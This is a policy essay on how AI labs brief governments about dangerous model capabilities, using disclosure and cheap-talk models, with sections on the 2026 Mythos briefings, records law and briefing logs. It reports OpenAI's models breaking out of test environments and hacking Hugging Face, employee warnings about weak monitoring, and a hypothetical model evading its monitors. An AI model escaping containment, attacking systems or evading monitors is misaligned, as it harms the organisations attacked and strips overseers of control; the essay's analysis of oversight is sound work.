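This simplifies to 1 − 2t + qt² = 0, so t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives the general form of this equation for companies and investors.

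With q = 0.75, t is 2/3, so the lab withholds the most dangerous third of its results. Out of 100 labs in this position, on average 50 disclose their results, 25 have none and 25 are hiding theirs. An official who hears nothing cannot tell the last two groups apart. The estimate of 2/3 is too high for the labs with no evidence, where the average danger is 1/2, and too low for the labs that are hiding a result, where it is 5/6.

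In such models, investors value a silent firm at the lowest level consistent with what they know, a property that *Damages and Materiality* (2024) calls the Minimum Principle. In the lab's case, silence looks worst to the official when the cutoff is 2/3, and would look less bad if the lab hid more results or fewer. The lab can therefore still gain by hiding its worst findings, even from the most suspicious reasonable official.

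Officials can reduce that gain by finding out whether the lab ran the tests, even if they never see the results. If q rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the lab withholds the top 24 percent of results, and at 0.99 only the top 9 percent. Finding out is hardest for models that a lab uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that officials also learn about a model on the market from users, outside researchers and competitors, but can't determine on their own which internal models exist.

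If the lab wants the official's estimate to be high, the same calculation applies in reverse. With q = 0.75, the lab withholds the weakest third of results, those below 1/3, and shows the rest. A lab selling to the Pentagon might leave out the tasks where its model failed, and the results it did show would still be true.

The official is worst off when the lab's motive is unknown. Suppose the lab is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one. Silence could then equally well hide a high result or a low one, so the official's estimate stays at 1/2 and unraveling never starts. A lab that wants to look harmless hides every result above 1/2, and a lab that wants to look powerful hides every result below it. On average, half of all results stay hidden, even if the official is certain that the lab has evidence.

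### When officials can't check a claim

All of this assumes that the lab can prove what it found, which it usually can't do in a phone call. Economists call such claims cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the better-informed side will in effect reveal only a range in which the true value lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

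If a lab always wanted officials to have the highest possible estimate of the danger, they would learn nothing from it, because it would say the same thing whatever it knew. They may learn something from a lab that wants them to be roughly right but a little more worried than the facts justify. Suppose the lab wants them to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is, so that its bias is 0.1. In the standard example, the danger is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what the official does and what that side wants.

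If the official believed exact numbers, a lab that had found 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the lab would add 0.2, and soon the official could learn nothing from the numbers. Only vague statements can remain credible. With a bias of 0.1, the official can learn at most whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The official then assumes 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high", the middle of each range.

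The lab has no reason to lie with either statement. At a danger of exactly 0.3, it wants the official to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 the lab prefers the official to hear "low", and above that it prefers "high". But the official hears "high" whether the danger is 0.35 or 0.95.

The formulas that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses to test the honesty of language models show how quickly bias reduces what the official can learn. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven ranges, 0.05 allows at most three, and 0.25 or more allows only one, so the official learns nothing. At any level of bias, the two sides can end up with the official ignoring everything the lab says and the lab having no reason to say anything useful. If the lab instead wants officials to be slightly less worried, a bias of 0.1 puts the dividing line at 0.7.

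Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "far ahead" in cybersecurity was about as precise as an unverified claim from an interested party can credibly be. Before any government tests, officials could conclude from it only that the model's cyber capabilities were strong. That was enough to justify warning the banks, but not to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release.

### The fear-mongering dispute

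In October 2025 Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He apparently meant that Anthropic was scaring governments into passing rules that it could afford to follow and smaller companies couldn't.

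Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a statement quoted in Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*, Amodei wrote that the company, the administration and leaders of all political views "want the same thing". Officials could learn little from these replies either, because Amodei would have written much the same whether or not Sacks was right.

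Sacks identified a real motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make a warning false. His charge fits Clark's essay better than the Mythos briefings, because nobody can test whether AI is a mysterious creature, whereas Britain's institute tested Mythos and found a significant improvement. His claim about startups is doubtful. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large frontier developers to give their staff an anonymous way to report concerns, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes. Such duties don't directly burden a company with ten employees, though Sacks was partly complaining about other state laws. He also had an interest of his own, since he was still an investor in AI companies.

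### The internal warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the New York Times report. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

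The Times saw the emails, so there is good evidence of the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

Officials would have struggled to learn about this in a briefing, because the two employees had no alarming test result to pass on. They believed that nobody would notice if a model misbehaved. A lab in that position can truthfully tell the government that it has no evidence of danger. Its records may even contain useful evidence that nobody has recognized yet. OpenAI wrote in its report on the attack that "some early signals" could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI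 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This exposes a weakness in Dye's model, which treats the probability that a lab has evidence as outside the lab's control. A lab partly controls that probability by choosing how closely to monitor its models. If it monitors little, it has fewer bad results to hide, and its silence looks less suspicious. OpenAI's executives gave the schedule as their reason, and there is no sign that they reasoned this way, but less monitoring has much the same effect on officials whatever the motive.

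The first disclosure came from an outsider, Hugging Face. It announced that it had detected an intrusion, probably by an AI agent acting on its own, and learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI then made its role public. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, 量子位's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了* reported. Meta also disclosed an incident. By August, lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials were calling for more scrutiny, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

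These disclosures look a lot like unraveling. After July everyone knew that labs ran such tests and kept records of them, so a lab that said nothing would have seemed to be hiding something. Anthropic and Meta may also have been alarmed, or afraid that another victim would come forward first. Either way, they spoke after people had learned from the Hugging Face attack what to ask about.

### Warnings close to a share offering

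*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a later survey of the subject, opens with the example of someone buying shares in a new public offering. The firm's officers show the buyer an audited financial statement, a forecast reviewed by the firm's bankers and "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". Officials at a capability briefing often see a demonstration but nothing audited, as at OpenAI's event in January 2025.

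In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its share offering, Amodei published an essay urging the leading labs to slow down together. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported that Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the American housing market inspired *The Big Short*, called the appeals self-serving. 梦瑶 (2026), in *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出*, a post on a Chinese technology blog, lists his reasons. Burry didn't think current models were dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, and he thought one would suit the companies already ahead. He also argued that a share offering needs hype, and that describing AI as powerful enough to be dangerous creates it. If progress stalled anyway, the labs could tell investors that they had slowed down on purpose.

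Burry's motives are plausible, but the evidence suggests warnings can also hurt an offering. Some investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about making money, according to 量子位. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, quit Anthropic in September with a note saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought the note could sink the $2.3 trillion deal, according to Duprey's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026). Sacks called for an investigation of Anthropic and a halt to its offering, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026).

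Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). A chief executive interested only in the share price would probably have been more reassuring. Basu reported that OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is also hard to explain as hype, although OpenAI still had investors to impress, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

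The two companies also struck different tones before Astra's release, when both were preparing to go public. OpenAI sounded cautious and limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity skills to trusted testers. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, was loosening its safeguards. It said its new models would intervene 85 percent less often in medical and biology questions, according to Axios. The difference suggests that preparing to go public does not reliably push labs either to advertise danger or to hide it.

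Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies can face lawsuits for leaving out a serious risk but rarely for including one. A careful lawyer would probably put it in any AI company's prospectus. The spending commitments in the footnotes are more informative, because they are specific and a company can face penalties for misstating them. Officials at a private briefing seldom get figures that carry similar penalties.

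### Reputation, rivals and staff

The basic models describe a single conversation, but labs and officials meet repeatedly. A lab caught hiding a result can expect officials to doubt what it tells them later. *The Kind of Silence* accounts for this by letting a firm use the cutoff only some of the time, while investors adjust how they interpret its silence. Concern for its reputation is most likely to keep a lab honest when officials eventually find out the truth, and less likely to when one decision, such as launching a model shortly before a share sale, is worth more to the lab than years of trust.

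A rival can change the result more. Suppose a rival also has evidence about the lab's model with probability 0.75, independently of the lab, and wants officials to think the model is dangerous. If both companies stay silent, officials now estimate the danger at 1/2. The lab shows any result below 1/2, and the rival shows any result above it. Officials learn the truth 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The improvement is greatest for the most dangerous third of results, which the lab alone would never have shown and which officials now see three times in four.

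Amazon's report on Fable 5 also came from an outside company, though one with a stake in Anthropic. Officials should still check what such a company tells them, because it may leave out facts that favor the lab it is reporting on. They also can't rely on rivals for information when the labs share an interest in withholding it. If every lab would lose from a new rule on biological risks, all of them have a reason to keep quiet about those risks.

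Staff are another source that a lab can't fully control. The Times learned about the warnings at OpenAI from employees who had no permission to speak publicly. But its report appeared on 29 September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face and too late to help officials prevent it. Staff may also know no more than they have already said in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Stan. His estimate is an informed opinion, but officials can't check it as they could a test record.

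The models also assume that officials want to know the truth, but some may prefer good news. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei on 5 October that he didn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He objected to the company's "panic-inducing commentary" and wanted to hear more about how AI could defend the country. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

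Moreno had a point, because investors deserve an honest account of the risks. But if a lab expects an attack on its share offering whenever it gives a warning, it has one more reason to say nothing, even when the danger is real.

### What makes a briefing credible

A claim is more useful when officials can check it. If a lab says its model finds serious flaws in hospital software, officials can ask for three of the flaws and have an engineer try to reproduce them. This makes lying much harder. But the lab still chooses what to show, so officials also need to know what the lab tested, when, and which tests it skipped.

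Officials should ask every lab the same specific questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the fact sheets that companies fill in voluntarily when they offer AI systems to local governments. It concludes that buyers shouldn't rely on the sheets for rigorous technical evaluation, and suggests the same problem may arise wherever companies answer open-ended questions about their own systems. A lab asked to "describe any cyber risks" can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing, but if officials ask for its score on a named test, it has to give the score, refuse or lie.

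Outside evaluators can make a lab's silence more informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses having evaluators work inside a lab, as METR has done in pilot projects. An agreement might let the lab block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. The paper warns that this disclosure could create a false sense of security if people took participation as proof of good practice. Because officials would know that the evaluators had finished their work, Dye's model suggests instead that a blocked report is probably bad news, unless the lab can show that it contained something like unpatched flaws that would help criminals.

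When outsiders publish their own analysis, readers can also compare it with the company's. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack the same day OpenAI published 37. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) could therefore point out what OpenAI had left out.

The government's own tests are especially valuable for checking claims that a model can't do something. A lab that wants to look harmless has little reason to keep trying to make the model do it after the first failures, but a government tester can continue for another week.

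Officials should give more weight to agreement between sources whose interests differ. In August 2026 more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter predicting more and increasingly complicated AI-powered attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so their signatures are not all independent confirmations of the prediction, though it may well be right. An official could learn more from two people with opposing interests, such as an engineer at one lab and a tester at a competitor, if both can show their evidence.

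## Who is left out and what record remains

Informal channels leave out many companies, agencies and governments, often without anyone deciding to exclude them. Officials can't compare claims from labs they don't hear from, or act on warnings that don't reach them. These channels also leave few records, so an outsider may never learn that a conversation took place.

### Companies without an invitation

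Small labs are the easiest to overlook. Forlini reported that some complained in August 2026 about the White House's unpublished testing framework, which officials showed only to selected companies.

Developers of open-weight models had a similar complaint before Trump returned to office. When the Department of Homeland Security named an AI safety board in April 2024, critics objected that open-source developers had no seat, according to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*. Officials have a particular reason to hear from these developers early, because nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

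A firm can also fall out of favor. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which would have included autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for companies associated with foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. Anthropic still got a West Wing meeting because of its Mythos model. A lab in the same dispute with an ordinary model would probably have waited much longer, and officials would have heard little about what it was training next.

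### Agencies, Congress and the states

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the Office of the National Cyber Director had not given the agency clear rules for using the model. Federal technology leaders had privately complained that the office hadn't briefed them adequately on using Mythos to scan for vulnerabilities.

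It is unclear why CISA had to wait, but the agency was poorly staffed to receive a warning from a lab. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and had never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. Other agencies didn't know whether they were allowed to use Mythos. When they asked the White House budget office, it replied by email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

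In Congress, labs mostly brief the committees that deal with security or technology, sometimes in classified sessions, so an agriculture committee member whose district has three rural hospitals may learn from the news about a model that can hack. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill that would create a standing Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing frontier models before release. The bill's definition covers serious risks to public health and the economy as well as national security, so it is broader than the June order's tests for hacking.

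State governments have a strong claim to be briefed, since the small-town water plants and hospitals that worried Vance are in their territory. But the published accounts of his call with technology chiefs don't mention any governors. OpenAI did brief some states on GPT-5.4-Cyber that April. States it didn't brief had to wait for the federal government to pass on information.

### Foreign governments and Mythos

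A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Bessent had already warned the American banks. Finance chiefs from other countries wanted the same information, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*, and nobody outside the talks knew how much detail Anthropic was giving people abroad. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model an "unknown unknown".

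Politico asked eight European national cyber agencies about Mythos that month. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). German banks were presumably as exposed as British ones, but Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024 and had already tested Mythos.

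Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A bank that can search its own systems with Mythos can fix flaws that a rival without it doesn't know about.

Euro-area finance ministers discussed the model in Brussels on 4 May, when no EU government had access to it. A senior EU official said that governments were hearing only rumors about what it could do, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. But that evening the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission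 is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Perhaps the Commission had not yet told the national governments, or the official gave little weight to a briefing without access. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had met with Anthropic "four or five" times, PYMNTS reported.

Anthropic could not decide alone who got access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that the White House had blocked for weeks the company's proposal to give the model to roughly 70 more organizations, and according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access. But Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model,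 IAPP reported. On 1 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos.

The security argument for this caution was that each new user of a hacking model gives spies another place to steal it from. That argument supports limiting access to the model much more than it supports leaving an allied finance ministry without a description of the danger.

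### What American law makes officials keep

When Amodei met Wiles and Bessent on 17 April 2026, two laws governed their notes. Wiles works in the White House, so the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers hers. They belong to the public, but nobody can request them until five years after the administration ends (which would be January 2034). The president can restrict some kinds of records for up to twelve years. Bessent runs a department, so the Federal Records Act covers his notes, and anyone can request them now under the Freedom of Information Act.

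On the day of the meeting, the White House's legal duty to keep records was in dispute. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had declared the Presidential Records Act "invalid in its entirety", according to a complaint filed by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and another group. The White House said it would keep preserving records anyway, according to Lucas's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* (2026). On 20 May Judge John D. Bates ruled that the White House must obey the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). His order covers the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. In the seven weeks before the ruling, White House staff could cite an official opinion that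 they had no legal duty to keep notes of a conversation with a lab.

Departments must record substantive decisions and commitments even when officials reach them orally. The Commerce Department therefore had to document its decision to restrict Fable 5. It is less clear whether the Treasury had to record what Jassy said by phone the day before, since he was only passing on a warning. If officials take notes, they must preserve them, but no rule requires a transcript.

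People who request such notes often run into Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that someone outside the government supplied in confidence. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, but under a 2016 amendment the agency must foresee some harm to an interest the exemption protects.

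Most of what a lab tells officials about an unreleased model probably meets that standard. The government's own test results should in principle fall outside it, because no company supplied them, but agencies can still withhold those results on other grounds, particularly if they are classified.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires much more openness. Congress passed it over concerns that hundreds of panels, many full of industry insiders, were advising the government out of public view. An advisory committee must have a charter and a balanced membership. It must normally announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend and keep detailed minutes.

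But the act applies only to groups, so it doesn't cover a lab's chief executive meeting a minister alone. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a group needs, in large measure, an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Government rules also exclude gatherings where people give individual advice or exchange facts. Vance's conference call probably falls outside the act for both reasons, since he assembled the executives once and each could speak for their own company. Congress could hardly have covered such calls in the same way, because if Jassy's warning had required public notice 15 days ahead, it would have come long after most of the harm it was meant to prevent.

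| Contact | Main law | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive meets the White House chief of staff | Presidential Records Act | Nothing before 2034, and possibly later |
| Chief executive phones a cabinet secretary | Federal Records Act and Freedom of Information Act | Calendar entries and any notes, minus confidential business information |
| Lab briefs the NSA | The same two laws | Very little, because most of it is classified |
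| Lab briefs House committee staff | Neither information law applies to Congress | What members choose to reveal; the House normally keeps committee records closed for 30 years |
| Standing advisory committee | Federal Advisory Committee Act | Charter, members, minutes and open meetings, unless an exemption applies |

### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The AI Safety and Security Board gave labs a formal way to advise the secretary of homeland security. A one-page public notice from the Department of Homeland Security, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), set out the board's rules. The secretary chaired the board and could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms. The membership had to include a balance of expertise, and members were to give "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic" advice on AI in critical infrastructure.

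ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reproduces the list of those who joined, which includes Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, the head of Delta Air Lines, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the leader of a civil rights group. Representatives of states, cities and AI users therefore heard the labs' advice and could dispute it. Because the department published the names, open-source developers could see that they had been left out and complain.

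Yet the board was exempt from the advisory committee law. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary grant such exemptions, and the reason given in the notice was the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". The public knew who sat on the board and could read the framework on AI in critical infrastructure that it helped to write in November 2024, but had no right to attend its meetings. The board was also poorly suited to urgent warnings, because a lab that had just found a dangerous capability would have been very unlikely to describe it in front of several competitors and an airline.

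### Published lists in Britain and the EU

British departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organizations. The technology ministry's list for July to September 2025, which DSIT (2025) last updated that December, includes this entry:

| Minister | Date | Name of individual or organisation | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | 2025-07-30 | Anthropic | Meeting to discuss AI. |

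Nearly all of Anthropic's work is on AI, so the last column gives almost no information beyond the company's name. A reader can't tell who came, how long they stayed or whether they mentioned Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released six days later. Some entries are more informative, such as the one for the AI company Cohere on 1 July, which mentions progress under an agreement with the government and the use of AI in public services.

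Documents released under Britain's freedom-of-information law show how much an entry in DSIT's quarterly list of meetings can omit. According to the list, Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 10 February 2025 "to discuss the AI ecosystem in the UK, and AI policy". Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports that the released documents show Kyle asked for a follow-up discussion on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at any task. The list is still valuable because people can use it to find out which meetings to ask about. Someone used it in April 2025 to request ministers' briefings on technology companies and got a partial answer from DSIT two months later.

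The lists have large gaps. For special advisers, the political aides who often handle a minister's contacts, DSIT published gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, but no other meetings. If a lab bought an adviser lunch, the lunch should appear in the hospitality list, but the adviser could have met the lab's head of policy in the office every week without an entry. *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government dissolved DSIT in July 2026 and divided up its work. In September the official data catalogue still had no DSIT meetings after March, so it didn't cover the weeks when governments were urgently seeking information about Mythos.

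Since January 2025, European Commission members have had to disclose more about their meetings with interest representatives. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) requires them to publish the date, place, organization and subject within two weeks of each meeting, along with minutes of the main points raised and the positions expressed. A companion decision covers Commission managers. The minutes don't name the people who spoke for a company.

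These minutes can be informative. Notes from OpenAI's meeting with the office of the EU's competition chief on 24 September 2025 show that the company complained about the difficulty of competing with entrenched companies. Journalists quoted the notes about two weeks later, as in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025). Other minutes are nearly empty. Hoedeman, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found minutes of meetings with Dombrovskis's staff that were 21 to 39 words long.

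The rule also exempts spontaneous meetings and meetings held to answer the Commission's "direct and specific requests" for facts, data or expertise. The Commission therefore had to publish minutes if Anthropic came to argue about regulation, but probably not if it had asked Anthropic for data on what Mythos could do. The rule is meant to expose lobbying, so it can miss a capability briefing altogether.

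People can still request documents about such a meeting, but the process can be slow. In March 2024 Vranken asked for the notes of a Commission meeting with Anthropic's Jack Clark (*Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*). The Commission released a document in April with parts blacked out to protect commercial interests. Vranken appealed within days, and more than five months later he still had no decision, though the legal limit was 15 working days.

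### How much should stay confidential

Labs would probably tell officials less if they expected their comments to appear in the news. OpenAI's complaint about its rivals is evidence against applying this argument to all contacts, since the company spoke freely to an office that publishes minutes. But OpenAI wanted something from that office. A lab that reports a failure of its own model has much more to lose, so the argument is stronger for capability briefings than for lobbying.

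Trade secrets justify withholding how a lab trained a model or when it plans to launch. They seldom justify hiding that a meeting took place, although there are exceptions. For example, a log showing that two labs had suddenly begun visiting the NSA's codebreakers in autumn 2026 would have given foreign spies a useful hint. The best reason for secrecy is the danger of helping attackers, which usually shrinks once the owners of the affected systems fix them.

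Secrecy harms officials as well as the public. A small lab that gets harsher terms than a rival can't prove it if nobody wrote down the rival's terms. Mistakes also take longer to correct. Accounts still differ on which Anthropic model Amazon's researchers had jailbroken, and Anthropic could have corrected any error in minutes if the Treasury had sent it a half-page note of Jassy's call.

New officials also need to know what labs told their predecessors, and the surviving records may not show this. Emails released by Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), show that a minister's office offered Anthropic a half-hour meeting on 1 April 2026, six days before the company announced Mythos, and that Anthropic asked for 31 March instead. A successor could learn from these emails that a meeting was planned, but would need a note of the conversation to find out what Anthropic said about its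 models.

Most reasons for secrecy concern public disclosure in the first few months, while much of the harm comes from having no record. Governments can therefore keep a confidential log of briefings. Each entry would list the date, the people present, the model, the lab's main claims, any documents it handed over and what officials promised in return. The lab would get a copy and could correct it. Inspectors general and the relevant committees of Congress could read the log, and an agency like CISA could at least see that the NSA had received a briefing.

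The government could publish the dates of meetings and the names of those who attended each quarter. It could publish what was discussed a year later, or once any flaws discussed are fixed. Someone other than the lab and the officials who met it should decide what to hold back for longer, because both may want to hide a mistake.

A detailed log would attract spies, so entries should describe a flaw only in general terms and leave the technical papers in a classified system. Some officials might also avoid the log by using private phones. Keeping the log would take little work. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) reports that Commission officials logged 27,523 meetings with lobbyists in about 18 months. The rules cover more than 1,400 officials, so the average is roughly one meeting per official per month, and far fewer people deal with frontier labs. But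 a log for AI would have to include the factual briefings that the EU rule exempts, because a lab is most likely to describe a dangerous model in them.

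## What survives a quarrel or a change of administration

Some contact between American officials and AI labs survived two disruptions. In January 2025 President Trump took over from President Biden and dropped much of Biden's AI policy, and in March 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

### The change of president in January 2025

| Arrangement under Biden | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department | Trump ended them on his first day |
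| US AI Safety Institute | Continued, under the name CAISI from June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Continued in renegotiated form |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Stayed in place until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| White House support for testing models before release | Faded in 2025 and returned in spring 2026 |

Trump did not abolish the institute when he revoked Biden's executive order (Fortune, 2025). But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025 after a year in the job, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST's head had already left. Two weeks after Kelly's departure, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

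The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who are usually recent hires and easier to dismiss. A year-old institute has many of them, as does any office that has just recruited technical staff. Lawfare noted that the Biden White House had reported hiring 250 AI specialists by October 2024. Axios was too pessimistic in describing the institute as "gutted", as was Fortune in thinking it was effectively finished. The institute has since lost people, though, and no published count shows how many.

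In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still test models by agreement with the labs. It would also look for backdoors in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so he had no obvious reason to favor the administration.

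But CAISI's mission did get narrower when Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. If a lab had noticed in late 2025 that a model was trying to evade its monitors, CAISI's staff would have had no clear instruction to look into it, and by the following summer models were breaking out of test environments.

Biden's national security memorandum made the institute the main government contact for labs that volunteered their models for testing, and it lasted much longer than his executive order. Trump left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months before rescinding it in section 3(f) of his own memorandum, NSPM-11, which the White House published in June 2026. CAISI kept the role because Lutnick had already given it the same job.

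Both testing agreements remained in place after a change of president, a director's departure and the renaming of the institute. By May 2026 both were based on updated memorandums of understanding, a Commerce spokesperson told Axios. The agreements' survival doesn't prove that labs kept sending models throughout. NIST counts more than 40 evaluations but gives no dates for them, so testing may have slowed sharply while staff expected to be fired.

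CAISI survived the Trump administration's first year, so Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* exaggerates when it claims that the administration spent that year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of Biden's. The article is probably right, though, that officials returned to testing because Mythos alarmed them. Without such a model, CAISI might have remained a minor office. But when officials wanted tests, they already had experienced staff and two working agreements, and could sign up three more labs within a month of Anthropic's announcement.

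Britain's institute faced less disruption. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023, and the Labour government that replaced his in July 2024 kept it, changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name the following February. In July 2026 the government dissolved the institute's parent ministry, but its staff kept testing models and publishing results. In both countries, a testing body with its own staff outlasted the politicians who had set it up, though two countries are too few to support a general rule.

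### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The March 2026 quarrel was over contract terms. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration canceled the company's government contracts and labeled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting it.

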